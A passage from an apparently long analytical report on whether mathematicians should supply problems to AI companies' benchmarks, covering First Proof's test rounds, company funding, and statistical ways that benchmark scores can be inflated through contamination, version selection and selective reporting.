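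Someone who finds this troubling might still supply problems on better terms. She could keep ownership, prohibit in writing any training on her problems, and require the tester to withhold her solutions and use a service that does not save the text. Epoch's terms for the Tier 4 holdout set were already a step in this direction. Even with better terms, it would still be hard to check whether a company had complied. A contributor who would accept an enforceable contract therefore has a reason to negotiate, but anyone who requires proof of compliance has a reason to refuse nearly any arrangement in which the company sees her problem.

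### What else the arguments would rule out

If these arguments are sound, they may also count against things that most refusers still do, such as contributing to non-profit benchmarks. Polak accepts this and condemns Epoch by name. His reasoning would apply equally to First Proof, although academics run it, because developers can try to score well on any respected test. The advertising argument also applies, since a company can boast about a good result on an independent test, and the public has more reason to believe such a result.

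The worry about conflicting aims applies to fewer cases. It covers problems that a company commissions through a non-profit, but does not clearly apply to a test whose organisers take no direction from the companies and publish everything. The worry about control is also selective, because it depends on the access agreement. The association's commitment covers only commercial companies, but neither its founding announcement nor its October statement explains why someone who objects to advertising should accept that limit.

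Ordinary publication also helps AI companies, because they can train models on published papers. An author who publishes has even less control over later use than one who supplies a problem under contract. The association still expects its members to publish, and its second commitment concerns how they write what they publish. Those who publish but refuse to supply problems can argue that publication is fairer. A paper gives everyone the same knowledge under its author's name, while a supplied problem may give one company something that its competitors and the author's colleagues cannot see. This defence works for someone who objects to giving a company special help, but not for someone who thinks it wrong to help the company at all.

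Members' use of the models is the most awkward case for the association. A subscriber pays the company and sends it any unpublished question she types into a chatbot, much as Epoch's contributors did when they tested their problems on o4-mini. A member outside the AI-free caucus could do this every week while refusing on principle to write a benchmark problem. The association says it supports colleagues who choose not to use AI, but it lets members decide for themselves. That probably makes it easier to recruit people who dislike the companies but find their products useful.

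Other opponents take a stricter position. *News, rumors, gossip*, a post in the newsletter Silicon Reckoner, describes the preprint *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, which argues for total opposition to using AI in mathematics. The post also quotes Tasmin Chu, a graduate student at Caltech, who believes that mathematicians "have moral obligations to resist AI companies" and wants a moratorium on asking language models to prove new theorems. These positions avoid the association's inconsistency, but they would require mathematicians to give up much more.

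### Who has actually stopped

Few mathematicians have described their own decision to stop writing benchmark problems. Levine nearly withdrew but never sent the email saying so. The LessWrong author meemi said that some FrontierMath contributors would definitely have refused if they had known about OpenAI's role, but did not name them. Polak criticises the people who wrote the problems but does not say that he was ever one of them. Chu advised other mathematicians not to work for AI companies after OpenAI announced that its model had constructed a non-sofic group, an algebraic object whose existence had long been in doubt. Chu did not describe giving up any such work.

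Signatures on general declarations don't show who refuses to supply problems. A Fields medallist can deplore the industry's conduct, or a mathematician can sign a letter against the Mathathon, without promising to withhold problems. Some people turned down offers for reasons that had little to do with principle, such as distrust of Epoch's messages about Tier 4. Others may have refused on principle without telling anyone.

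The association's members have at least made a specific public promise, but their number does not show how many problems the companies have lost. The membership list gives names and marks those who have joined the AI-free caucus. It doesn't record who had written for a benchmark before joining or who had received an offer, so it doesn't distinguish a specialist who gives up $7,500 by refusing to supply a problem from a colleague whom no company would have approached.

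## The case for independent, public tests

Mathematicians who distrust company benchmarks can refuse to take part, but they can also test the models themselves. Supporters of this approach want mathematicians to write the problems, run the models and publish everything, so that nobody has to rely on a company's account of its own score. First Proof is the main example. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as a way for mathematicians to regain control of a story that technology companies had been telling.

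When testers publish the problems and answers, readers can judge for themselves whether the problems were hard and the answers good. Outsiders could not do this with o3's FrontierMath score.

### Questions with encrypted answers

Eleven mathematicians organised First Proof's first round in February 2026. The questions came from their own research, and most were lemmas, smaller results needed to prove a larger theorem. Abouzaid and colleagues chose such questions because models had become very good at searching the literature. If an answer is already in a paper, a correct response may show only that the model found it. None of the answers had appeared online or in a talk.

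The authors chose questions whose proofs took about five pages or less because of the technical limitations of public models at the time. Many of the questions were therefore too small to publish on their own. They tried about twenty candidates on models from Google and OpenAI, and kept a question only if the model could restate it correctly and did not find an existing answer the authors had missed.

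On 5 February they published ten questions with encrypted answers, and released the answers on the night of 13 February. In between, anyone could try the questions on any model, and the models could search the web. The authors took no funding for the project, and none of them worked for or advised an AI company while it lasted.

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. Once the authors release the key, anyone can unscramble the file from 5 February and compare it with the published answers. Changing a line of a proof would have changed the scrambled file, and it would be extremely hard to find a second key that turned the old file into a different readable proof. The file shows that the authors had these answers before anyone submitted a model's attempt, so they cannot have borrowed an argument from a model or adjusted their answers afterwards. It doesn't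 show that the answers are correct or that nobody else had seen them.

Google DeepMind also needed evidence of when it had produced its solutions, because its internal rules kept it from publishing them before the official answers came out. It emailed them to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline, and Abouzaid later confirmed that they had arrived in time. Readers have to trust him about when the email arrived, whereas anyone can check an encrypted file.

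First Proof can use each question only once, because later models may find or learn the published answer. Since no question is reused, it matters less that a company's servers receive the questions during a test. Epoch AI can give FrontierMath's secret problems to one model after another, but most mathematicians cannot see the problems to judge them.

### Round one: ten questions and several totals

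In the organisers' own tests, public models including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think produced confident proofs for all ten questions. Only the proofs for the ninth and tenth were correct, according to Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. The precautions against contamination had also failed twice. A nearly identical proof of the ninth result already existed, and an archived copy of the website of Martin Hairer, one of the authors, contained a proof sketch for the first question, though the models still could not fill in its gaps.

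Companies did better with models that the public could not use. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) describes running an internal model that was still in training on all ten questions. OpenAI first thought that six of the answers were probably correct, then withdrew one and revised its estimate to at least five. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, or asked it to expand part of a proof after experts had commented. For some questions, they submitted the best of several attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation.

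*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's research system Aletheia answered six questions correctly, with no human help in writing its proofs, and gave no answer to the other four. The team ran two versions and chose the better answer to each question. By the team's own assessment, one version solved four questions and the other five, so choosing between them added at least one to the total.

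The experts Google DeepMind consulted were unanimous about five of the six answers. Five of seven accepted the other, a proof about smoothing surfaces. Feng and colleagues found that these seven essentially agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether a proof with some sketchy steps was "publishable after minor revisions", the team's standard for a correct answer.

First Proof did not officially mark the submissions. The Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* reports that mathematicians discussed them on an online forum and that some were nearly impossible to check. It says the models together solved at least six of the ten questions. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Johnson the number was around six to eight. Together, the lists from OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover eight questions, or seven without the disputed proof,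 but each company judged its own answers.

### Round two: First Proof runs the tests

For the second round, in June 2026, the organisers set up a non-profit foundation and ran all the tests themselves. Williams explained in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) that they accepted only systems built on publicly available models because they saw the test as a public service. Entrants had to submit a program that could answer ten problems within 24 hours without human help, and to let First Proof publish the program, the answers and the logs, whatever the result.

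OpenAI was the only company to accept these rules. It entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a one-page prompt. The other three entrants were university teams that used harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and have it check and revise its work. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) both relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Princeton's Momus used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

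Seventeen mathematicians contributed the ten problems and promised not to work for AI companies from March to September. Before the test, they also wrote down what was new in their proofs and how hard they thought the problems were, so readers could compare these expectations with the results. Richard Schwartz, for example, had adapted a problem from his own theorem about paper Möbius bands. He wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof, and two of the solutions did not cite his paper.

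Thirty referees met at Harvard for two days to mark the answers. Each answer carried an animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, so the referees could not tell which system had written it. An answer passed if it needed no more than minor revisions, which covered the top two of the four grades. Nature called the exercise the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal marking by mathematicians.

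ProofCouncil did best, passing six problems. It submitted nothing for a seventh problem because of repeated errors from OpenAI's servers, but it would probably have solved that one too, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it on its own. News reports gave the best result as six or seven. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness each passed five, and Momus passed one.

The referees' reports give details that these totals leave out. ProofCouncil answered a question about randomly disturbed heat flow with a new argument, which established a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the contributors' own proof. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro based its answer to a geometry problem on a theorem it attributed to a paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem. Abouzaid and colleagues also noticed that the models often wrote out the routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over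 the hardest ones.

### Round three: marks for leaving a problem alone

A third round followed in October 2026, with proofs of up to twelve pages. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five entrants. Anthropic took part for the first time, with a harness called Siege. Another newcomer, Humanize, used Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

The referees now marked correctness, exposition and the crediting of earlier work separately. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and an answer needed at least 0.5 to count as correct. Submitting nothing earned zero, so a system could score higher by skipping a problem than by submitting a bad proof. Siege attempted five of the ten problems and solved three.

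First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil had solved nine problems and GPT-6 Astra seven, and that each of the ten had been solved by at least one system. It said that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model had each improved by two problems, a comparison that credits ProofCouncil with the problem it lost to server errors in June. *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two rounds because the problems and the marking had changed. The models' scholarship was still weaker than their mathematics, and only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers had adequate citations.

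### What ten problems can show

A system that solves six problems out of ten could have a long-run success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88% on problems of the same kind. If its true rate were 26%, it would solve six or more in only about one test in forty, and if the rate were 88%, it would solve six or fewer about as rarely. Statisticians call this range a 95% confidence interval, and the table gives it for each system in the two rounds that First Proof marked.

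| Round | System | Main model | Solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | ProofCouncil | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 6 | 26–88% |
| June 2026 | UCLA harness | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 19–81% |
| June 2026 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | – | 5 | 19–81% |
| June 2026 | Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0–45% |
| October 2026 | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 | 55–100% |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 7 | 35–93% |
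| October 2026 | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 12–74% |
| October 2026 | Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 7–65% |
| October 2026 | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | 0–31% |

Most neighbouring scores are too close to rank the systems. ProofCouncil beat GPT-6 Astra by nine to seven, but if the two were equally good and luck decided each problem that only one of them solved, one would still finish two or more ahead at least half the time. But luck alone would produce a gap as large as ProofCouncil's nine to nil lead over Humanize only about once in 250 times.

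Measuring a success rate precisely would require a much larger test. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either side of 60% would take about 370 problems. With three referees for every problem, as in June, First Proof would have to recruit about 1,100.

Even then, a score of 60% would not mean that a model can answer 60% of the questions in a mathematician's research, because the organisers choose problems with short proofs and try to balance fields and difficulty. In round two they also tried the candidate problems on several models. None of the models solved any of the final ten, so the test probably contained fewer easy questions than ordinary research does.

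Abouzaid and colleagues, the organisers, acknowledged at the start that ten questions were too few for the first round to count as a benchmark. They called the second round a formal benchmark, although it was no larger, because they now controlled the tests and the marking. A small test can be enough for their stated goal of informing mathematicians and the public about what AI systems can do. One new and correct proof shows that a system can produce such a proof, though not how often it will.

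First Proof's October announcement went further, concluding that open-weight systems lag much further behind the best closed ones in research mathematics than they do on general benchmarks. But First Proof had tested only one open-weight model in one harness, and it notes in its own glossary that a model can perform very differently in another harness. The result is therefore good evidence about how Humanize performs, but much weaker evidence about open-weight models in general.

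### Larger academic tests

Other academic tests use more problems or cost less to mark, but give up some of First Proof's advantages. IMProofBench, whose team also built ProofCouncil, requires research-level proofs. It keeps its problems private to reuse them, so outsiders cannot examine them as they can First Proof's. A computer marks some of the smaller questions within each problem, but experts must still check the full proofs.

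RealMath collects questions automatically from papers that appeared after a model's training data ended. The questions can be made public and replaced regularly, and a computer can mark the short answers. This method favours fields such as probability and statistics, where theorems more often end in a formula or number. It also doesn't prevent a model with web access from finding the source paper.

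*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes two further approaches. Benchmarks in Leipzig has 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians, each with a single definite answer. A model that solved 60 of them would have an interval of about 50% to 70%, much narrower than First Proof's. However, a correct answer would not show that the model's reasoning was sound. OpenConjecture collects conjectures that human mathematicians have stated in their papers. Researchers can sample these at random, which avoids the suspicion that somebody picked problems to suit or defeat a model. But nobody has solved them, so referees have no known proof to help them judge an answer.

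### Referees' time and used-up problems

Thirty referees spent two days on 39 answers, or about a day and a half of expert time per answer, not counting the contributors' work or the time other experts spent checking the human proofs. Williams told Howlett that marking AI-generated solutions was "kind of a painful, thankless task". Mistakes can also be hard to find. In June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro misquoted a known result at the crucial step of one proof, an error the organisers thought a non-expert would struggle to spot.

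First Proof gives its referees modest research funding, and it introduced negative marking to discourage systems from submitting wrong answers. Siege omitted five answers, which spared the referees some reading, but Humanize submitted only proofs with major errors. Computers may eventually do more of the checking. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned most of June's answers and referee reports into a test for automatic proof checkers. The researchers blocked the checkers from visiting First Proof's website so they could not look up the verdicts.

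Public problems therefore remain useful, though not as evidence that a new model can solve something unfamiliar. Contributors also keep more of their work than one might expect, because six of the ten problems in June came from papers already in preparation. Those contributors mainly had to wait a few months before sharing their results. But the organisers still need new problems for each test. If a mathematician can supply three a year, a test of 370 problems would take a year's supply from more than 120 people.

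### Company money and free publicity

Only the first round took no company money. For the second, First Proof asked companies whose systems it was considering for unrestricted donations, and Anthropic and OpenAI donated. Both also supported the third round, as did Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Abouzaid and colleagues disclosed the donations from Anthropic and OpenAI with June's results. They said company money helped pay for creating problems and marking answers, but not for the editors or directors.

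Unlike OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, these donations give the donors no ownership of the problems or private access to the solutions. The referees also do not know whose answers they are marking. But the test still depends partly on money from the companies it evaluates, and a company can stop giving if it dislikes the results. A mathematician who refuses on principle to take part in anything AI companies fund would have to refuse First Proof as well.

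Companies also gain publicity from an independent test, and possibly useful problems for a model in training. OpenAI published its first-round results within a day of the deadline. One of its researchers called the questions "the perfect testbed" for the model the company was training and described watching it solve more of them as training went on. First Proof had given the company good problems for a week at no cost, and a chance to promote a model that nobody else could use.

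The later rules make such promotion harder because a company must enter a public model and cannot hide its failures. As a result, some of the coverage was less flattering to the industry, including the June headline that gave AI a "C–". Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* had already welcomed the first round as a rare chance for journalists to cover mathematics and AI without industry sponsorship. But the organisers want to report accurately what the models can do, so the industry still gets good publicity when the models do well. In October, First Proof announced in its own headline that frontier systems had solved "up to 9/10 problems".

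Testing only public models also leaves out some of the strongest ones. In February, the organisers got two correct answers from public models, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind counted at least five and six, respectively, from their own systems. First Proof could have learned more about the companies' internal models by testing them, but other mathematicians could not have repeated the results.

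## The case for continuing to supply AI companies

First Proof tests only public models, but companies often have stronger ones that nobody else can run. Mathematicians who want a say in how those models are tested have to work with the companies, or with organisations that the companies pay. Those who do make four arguments between them, though few make all four: society needs early and accurate measurements of AI, companies pay for tests that universities do not fund, participants can shape the tests and the tools, and better models help research.

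### Why experts write the problems

Epoch AI says it created FrontierMath to help the public and the AI community understand what models can do. Models quickly outgrow easier tests, so Epoch needed problems that only specialists could write and check.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, contributed to FrontierMath and sits on the editorial board for Epoch's collection of open problems. He supports such testing, but in an interview with Epoch AI before that collection launched, he argued that benchmarks mostly measure knowledge. A person who needs an intermediate result must guess that it might be true and then prove it or find it, which takes a lot of reasoning, whereas a model trained on the literature can recall it. Litt thought that a person who matched the models' FrontierMath scores would probably be a very successful researcher, which the models at that time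 were not.

Greg Burnham, who interviewed him for Epoch, had some evidence for this. FrontierMath problems have separate ratings for the background knowledge, length of calculation and creativity they require. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and GPT-5 both did worse on problems with high ratings for background or calculation, but the creativity rating made no difference. Litt's explanation fits these results, but they could also mean that the models handled creative problems well, or that creativity is hard to rate.

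Litt also explained why experts often write problems that models soon solve. Experts are busy, so they tend to choose something they already know how to do, which existing techniques can solve. If they try to write something harder, they may write a problem in a neighbouring field that its specialists would find easy. He expected models to saturate any benchmark limited to what a person can do in a few hours. Models had saturated FrontierMath's top tier by September 2026.

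Some contributors put more work into their problems. Burnham recalled one who set himself a two-week research project and found his Tier 4 problem while working on it. Another FrontierMath contributor, commenting on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, had treated resistance to guessing as critical but thought the problems varied greatly in this respect. A hard test probably requires expert authors, but they also need time and clear instructions.

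### Open problems as a measure

An open problem avoids one of these weaknesses, because its author cannot have built it around a solution she already knew. But it may still be easy. Litt pointed out that many questions remain open because only about ten people understand the terms and none has had time to think about them. He therefore wanted mathematicians to say in advance which problems they considered hard, so that nobody could revise the judgement after a model succeeded.

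Epoch's collection partly follows this advice by grading each problem's importance beforehand. According to Epoch AI, a problem in the lowest grade, "Moderately Interesting", must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. A "Breakthrough" would interest the median mathematician in any field.

A fixed list also shows how often models fail. Litt remembered an OpenAI paper that reported attempts at about ten problems from conference proceedings, only one of which succeeded. If the company had announced only the success, readers would not have known about the failures. Epoch AI calls its collection "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's contributions to mathematics. The denominator is uncertain, though, because Epoch estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that its programs could check. The list also favours combinatorics and number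 theory, where solutions are more often objects that a computer can test.

The case of the Mathieu group M23 shows why it helps to record opinions of a problem before it is solved. Mathematicians wanted a polynomial with rational coefficients whose roots have exactly the symmetries of this group. Litt said he would be very excited to see a solution and thought it would take a "Manhattan project". Huang and colleagues solved the problem with help from AI in August 2026, and after Litt's remarks it would be hard to dismiss it as easy. Epoch AI at first credited humans, because the team could not separate its own reasoning from the AI's. A month later, Epoch introduced a "human + AI" label for collaborations in which AI had been instrumental.

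### The letter from Fellows of the Royal Society

Forty-two mathematicians wrote to Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society, the United Kingdom's academy of sciences, on 16 September 2026. In their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, the mathematicians, all Fellows or Foreign Members of the society, expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development and said none of them had any significant involvement with AI companies. Almost 200 researchers had signed by the next day, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026).

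The mathematician Ben Green explained their reasons in a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026). Green wrote that mathematicians "can see independently, and very clearly" that the speed of development is worrying, although people often suspect that talk of danger is hype from the companies.

The signatories seem to have formed this view after AI models solved open problems. *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026) quotes their letter, which describes how the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic went in three months from roughly the level of "a strong student" to solving multiple open questions. FrontierMath could hardly have shown this change, because its top tier was already close to saturation in June. The signatories could judge the new results without having written a problem for anyone.

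The letter therefore supports only part of the argument for supplying unpublished problems. It shows that mathematicians can recognise rapid progress and warn others about it. Some 300 people attended a Royal Society meeting on the subject in October, and Luckhurst reports that another 700 took part online. But companies can take open problems from the literature, so the warning did not depend on anyone supplying unpublished ones.

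Supporters of benchmarks could reply that supplied problems gave earlier warning of AI's progress. Scores on FrontierMath's lower tiers had risen steeply by late 2025, well before the Fellows wrote. Benchmark results also include failures, whereas a company can choose to announce only the open problems its models solve. This is a good argument for testing early, although the Fellows raised their concerns only after models had solved open problems.

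Green's appeal to independence also implies that a mathematician who supplies problems to a company may become a less convincing witness to what its models can do. Tao supported the letter and is a Fellow, but he could not sign it because he had collaborated with the AI industry.

### When a measurement helps the public more than the developer

A benchmark score can inform the public and help a developer choose between versions of a model. Jason Polak considers the help to developers reason enough to refuse to supply problems. Supporters have to show that the public gains more, and whether it does depends on how the test works.

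If a company already has hundreds of internal tests, its engineers learn little from one more, but a published score may be the only reliable information that outsiders get. The public probably gains more than the company, provided that an independent organisation tests every leading model and reports the results promptly. The balance shifts towards the company if it holds the problems and solutions, runs them whenever it likes and decides when to announce a score. OpenAI had much of this control when it presented o3.

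Very hard problems favour the public at first, and the developer's benefit grows as models improve. If every version of a model fails all 50 problems on a list, its developer learns nothing about which version is best. The public, however, learns from the first success that something has changed. Once one version solves 20 problems and another 25, the developer can use the list to guide development.

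The case for supplying problems is stronger when the problems are open and a program can check the answers. Litt noted that such problems come with a clear reward signal, so a company could try to train a model to solve them. So far, only OpenAI has bought access to Epoch's verifiers. If training on an open problem succeeded, mathematicians would at least gain a new solution, which they don't when a model learns to answer a question whose author already knew the answer.

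People also have to understand a score before it can inform them. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* describes how its author was "really freaked out" by o3's 25% score but later decided they had read too much into it. Elliot Glazer, FrontierMath's lead mathematician, expected the model to "crush" the International Mathematical Olympiad. Glazer acknowledged that secrecy made FrontierMath's results "less legible to the public" and was unsure that it was worth the effort.

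### Company money

Epoch AI defends taking OpenAI's money by arguing that good tests on this scale need substantial resources. It also thinks industry sponsors give a benchmark more influence in the field, which is plausible because a company that has paid for a test has a reason to run it and report the score.

The problems were fairly cheap. At Epoch's top rate of $1,000 per problem, the original 300 would have cost $300,000, or 0.15% of the United States government's annual spending on mathematics, which Litt put at about $200 million. Staff, reviewers and computing add to the cost, but a public funder could probably have afforded such a benchmark. Academics have also built smaller ones, such as IMProofBench.

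The better argument for company money is that it comes faster than a grant. Tier 4 was useful for only sixteen months, so a team that waited a year for a grant might have missed most of that period.

An organization can take company money without giving up ownership of its problems. Epoch's open-problems collection has a grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. Epoch owns the collection outright and spends the proceeds from selling verifier access on new problems. The main cost is paying mathematicians. The arrangement still gives Epoch a reason to keep its only customer happy.

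### Influence on the tests and the companies

Litt complained that many companies devote resources to a problem mainly to say they solved it. He thought some were doing real science and others mostly public relations. He hoped that a list chosen by mathematicians would direct some of the effort towards questions they care about. The editorial board can shape that list because it reviews every proposal.

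Mathematicians may also influence what the models do well. Litt suspected that models were stronger in optimisation because OpenAI employed experts in the field who had generated data and guided the training. If so, the models may be less useful in fields whose specialists stay away. But this was a guess, and it concerned employees rather than people who write a few test problems.

Martin Hairer, one of the 25 Fields medallists behind the declaration of a "severe misalignment", defends another kind of cooperation. He later joined the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) argues that mathematicians cannot easily complain about how companies publish results if they refuse to explain how to do it better. He adds that turning OpenAI down would have let the company portray them as "out of touch luddites". He also thought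 it would be hypocritical to avoid the first chance to talk to companies after the declaration had called on them to address the problems. Timothy Gowers joined the group too, although he had declined to sign the declaration, for reasons he gives in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026).

Hairer expected that companies might ignore the group's advice or use it for publicity. Jérôme Buzzi, commenting on Hairer's post, doubted that the companies wanted advice, since they could easily have hired academics to help them meet academic standards. The sceptics could soon cite OpenAI's October release, which came a week after AGMAI asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models.

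None of Hairer's reasons requires a mathematician to give problems to a company. Someone could advise OpenAI on citation and publication while refusing to write problems for its benchmarks. AGMAI goes further than many mathematicians who refuse to supply problems, by asking for testing to stop.

### Better models as research tools

Najib Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, uses models to find references, write code, look for counterexamples and attempt proofs. They have helped him return to ideas that had sat in his notes for years. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) sees no reason why a machine should be allowed to prove a lemma but not a main theorem. When an argument looks promising, he has two or three other models check it for mistakes, then reads it critically himself. His enthusiasm for the tools is not an endorsement of the companies, as he is also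 "extremely concerned" about AI's wider consequences.

In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues more broadly that the goal is to enlarge public mathematical knowledge, whoever or whatever makes the discoveries. He admits that he fears for his job, but he does not want to keep problems unsolved merely to protect a familiar way of working. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind expects mathematicians to learn to interpret AI's proofs, as they have learned to interpret long proofs by humans. According to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*, even Green told the Royal Society meeting that there was "potential for a golden age of mathematics", although he added that much of what mathematicians value was under threat.

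Litt was more cautious about the gains when he spoke to Epoch. He guessed that better literature searches raised productivity by no more than a percent or two, and he had perhaps never got a good idea from a model about a deep open problem. He did expect models to make it much easier to try simple ideas. Models have since improved greatly. In August 2026, an Anthropic researcher reported a Hadamard matrix of order 668, crediting three people and the company's model Claude. Epoch had added the problem to its list in February.

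It is harder to show that supplied problems produce such improvements. Yang-Hui He, who wrote problems for FrontierMath, describes in *AI and the power of human imagination* (2025) how AI revealed patterns in elliptic curves known as "murmurations" in his own research. But that discovery involved a tool for finding patterns in data, so it offers little evidence about whether test problems make better research assistants. Mathematicians had also been looking for the Hadamard matrix for decades before Epoch listed it.

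This argument also conflicts with the promise of neutral measurement. Supplied problems can improve models only if companies use them in development, either to train models or to choose between versions. Someone who wants better tools may welcome that, but a contributor who joined because OpenAI had promised not to train on FrontierMath cannot count such training as a benefit.

### Pay, rights and the terms supporters want

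Epoch AI paid mathematicians to write problems and also paid people to attempt them, so that it could compare models with humans. Its *FrontierMath competition* offered $150 for four and a half hours, about $33 an hour, plus a share of $10,000 in prizes. AGMAI's members are unpaid and have signed no agreement limiting what they say in public, apart from what Hairer calls "obvious confidentiality requirements".

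Contributors to the open-problems collection keep more freedom than FrontierMath's contributors did. Epoch publishes the questions, so the mathematicians who proposed them can discuss them and keep trying to solve them. If an AI system solves one, Epoch tells the proposer, who can help explain the solution. But proposers do not own the collection or control who buys the verifiers.

Some supporters of cooperation want more than the disclosure and holdout sets that Epoch now offers. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which was informed by a survey of more than 600 people, says that with each result a company should publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. AGMAI also wants companies to explain how they chose their problems and, when they release many results together, to report how many comparable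 problems their models failed to solve. It wants companies to help pay for the work of understanding the results, with established non-profit institutions deciding who gets the money.

Supporters pay less attention to consent to later use. The clearest demand for it comes from the Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians who are not campaigning to supply AI companies. According to The Next Web, they do not want companies to use their work without consent to train systems for purposes such as warfare and mass surveillance. Under Epoch's promises, a contributor can find out who will have access to her problem before she hands it over, but she cannot veto a new use afterwards unless she negotiates that right herself.

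## Can a score be trusted when the company has seen the problems?

Before handing over a problem, a mathematician can now find out whether an AI company will see it. She may also want to know how far she can trust the company's score afterwards. During the FrontierMath dispute, even some of OpenAI's critics doubted that it had trained a model on the benchmark. But a company that has a test's problems and answers can benefit from them in several ways, and a promise not to train on them rules out only some of these.

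### Four ways to raise a score

The crudest way to inflate a score is to train a model on the problems, so that it recalls an answer instead of working it out. A model can memorise FrontierMath's long numerical answers like any other text. A promise not to train on the problems prevents this if the company keeps it and no copy gets into the training data by accident.

Training on close variants is harder to exclude. An employee who has read the number theorist's problem about counting solutions could commission fifty similar ones with other equations and primes. A model trained on those would learn the technique, but its benchmark score would overstate how well it handles techniques it wasn't specifically trained on. A promise not to train on "the FrontierMath problems" permits this unless it also covers material derived from them. Staff could even do it unintentionally, by remembering which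 topics are common in the benchmark when they order new training material. The effect can be large. The small Llama-2 model's GSM8K score more than tripled after training on reworded test questions.

Even without training on the problems, a company can use the benchmark to choose between versions of a model, which may differ in training data, training length or settings. If it keeps the version with the highest score, that score partly reflects luck. A promise not to train on the problems doesn't rule this out, and OpenAI's broader assurance covered only o1 and o3.

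Finally, a company can report only its favourable runs, even if it keeps a promise not to train on the problems. A model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, so the company can repeat the test under different settings and announce the best result. It can do the same with a public benchmark, but outsiders can then rerun the test and notice.

### How much luck can add

Suppose a company tests ten versions of a model on the same 50 problems, and each version would solve 40% of such problems in the long run. Chance moves each version's score above or below 40%, with a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or about 6.9 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above 40%, or about 51%. On 50 new problems, the highest-scoring version would average 40%.

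The gain depends on the number of versions and the size of the test. With a hundred versions, the best should score about 57%. With ten versions and 300 problems, the best should score only about 44%. Scores on small tests are easier to inflate this way, and the original Tier 4 of FrontierMath had 48 private problems.

It is also extreme to assume that the versions' errors are independent, because versions of one model tend to solve the same problems. If half of the variance in the scores is shared by all ten versions, the expected best score on 50 problems falls from 51% to about 47.5%.

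Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. The table gives the reported share of problems that the model solved at least once in a given number of runs.

| Number of runs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once | 29% | 35% | 39% | 43% | 45% | 46% |

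A company that counted a problem as solved after any successful attempt could report 46% for a model that solves 29% in a single run. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent solved 27% of the problems in one run and 49% at least once in sixteen runs. Either kind of figure is legitimate if the company says which it is using. Repeated attempts can also raise a score only so far. Epoch picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another hundred attempts at each, but it solved none of them.

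Choosing the best complete run raises the score much less. A second run of GPT-5 added 5.4 percentage points to the share of problems solved at least once, which is the average chance that the model fails a problem on the first run and solves it on the second. If the model solves a problem with probability *p*, that chance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is also the variance of a single attempt. A run's score on 290 problems therefore has a standard deviation of √(0.054 / 290), or about 1.4 points, and the best of ten runs should be only about two points above the average. Different versions of a model presumably vary more than repeated runs of one version, so choosing the best version would raise the score more.

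Scores also depend on the test settings. GPT-5 scored 25% under Epoch's usual token limit and 29% with ten times as many tokens, though chance may explain part of the difference. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports on an Epoch analysis that found testers rarely disclose many of the settings that affect scores. A company can get a flattering score without cheating by trying several reasonable settings and stopping when it likes the result.

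### Comparing seen and unseen problems

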